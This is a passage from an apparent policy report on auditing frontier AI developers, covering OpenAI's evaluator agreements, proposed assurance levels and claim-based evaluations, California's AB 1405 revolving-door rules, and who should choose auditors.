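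OpenAI and its critics also disagree about how much access it promised. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's plan to give evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four organisations that OpenAI chose in November but argued that its agreements with them fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which doesn't mention employee-level access.

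OpenAI's choice of METR as an assessor points the other way. A few months earlier, METR had helped to document the attack on Hugging Face, which was highly embarrassing for OpenAI. A developer looking only for lenient evaluators would probably have chosen somebody else. But OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny at the time and needed evaluators that outsiders would trust, so its choice may not predict how developers will behave when fewer people are watching.

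### Proposed remedies

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is one of several proposals to stop audits from becoming a formality. Under it, a developer makes specific claims about safety, and an evaluator tries to verify or disprove them and reports publicly. For example, a developer might claim that its monitoring covers every AI agent used inside the company. Auditors are less likely to disagree about a precise claim than about whether the company is "safe". But a developer could choose claims that are easy to prove, so someone else would need to decide which claims it must make.

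*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The levels would let readers see when two favourable reports were based on very different amounts of work. This would help less if a lenient auditor could claim a high level without doing the work, so somebody would still have to check the auditors.

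Rules on staff moving between auditors and developers could also reduce capture, in which an auditor comes to favour the companies it is meant to check. An early version of AB 1405 barred auditors from accepting a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor's employee could write a favourable report and apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends. The law keeps a 12-month wait for people moving the other way, before they can audit something they worked on as the developer's employees.

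The developers will help set the standards. California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, and the companies that signed the accord will develop standards together. The developers know the technology best, and rivals may be quick to object to a standard that favours one of them, but they all gain from standards that are cheap to meet.

A government could also take the choice of auditor away from developers, as the pollution experiment in Gujarat did for factories. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can already evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Random assignment would be difficult while so few auditors are qualified, since a lottery among four or five organisations would often pick one that already works for the developer. A simpler first step would be to let developers keep choosing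 but make them report every auditor they hire, and to allow an outgoing auditor to tell its successor and the government why it left.
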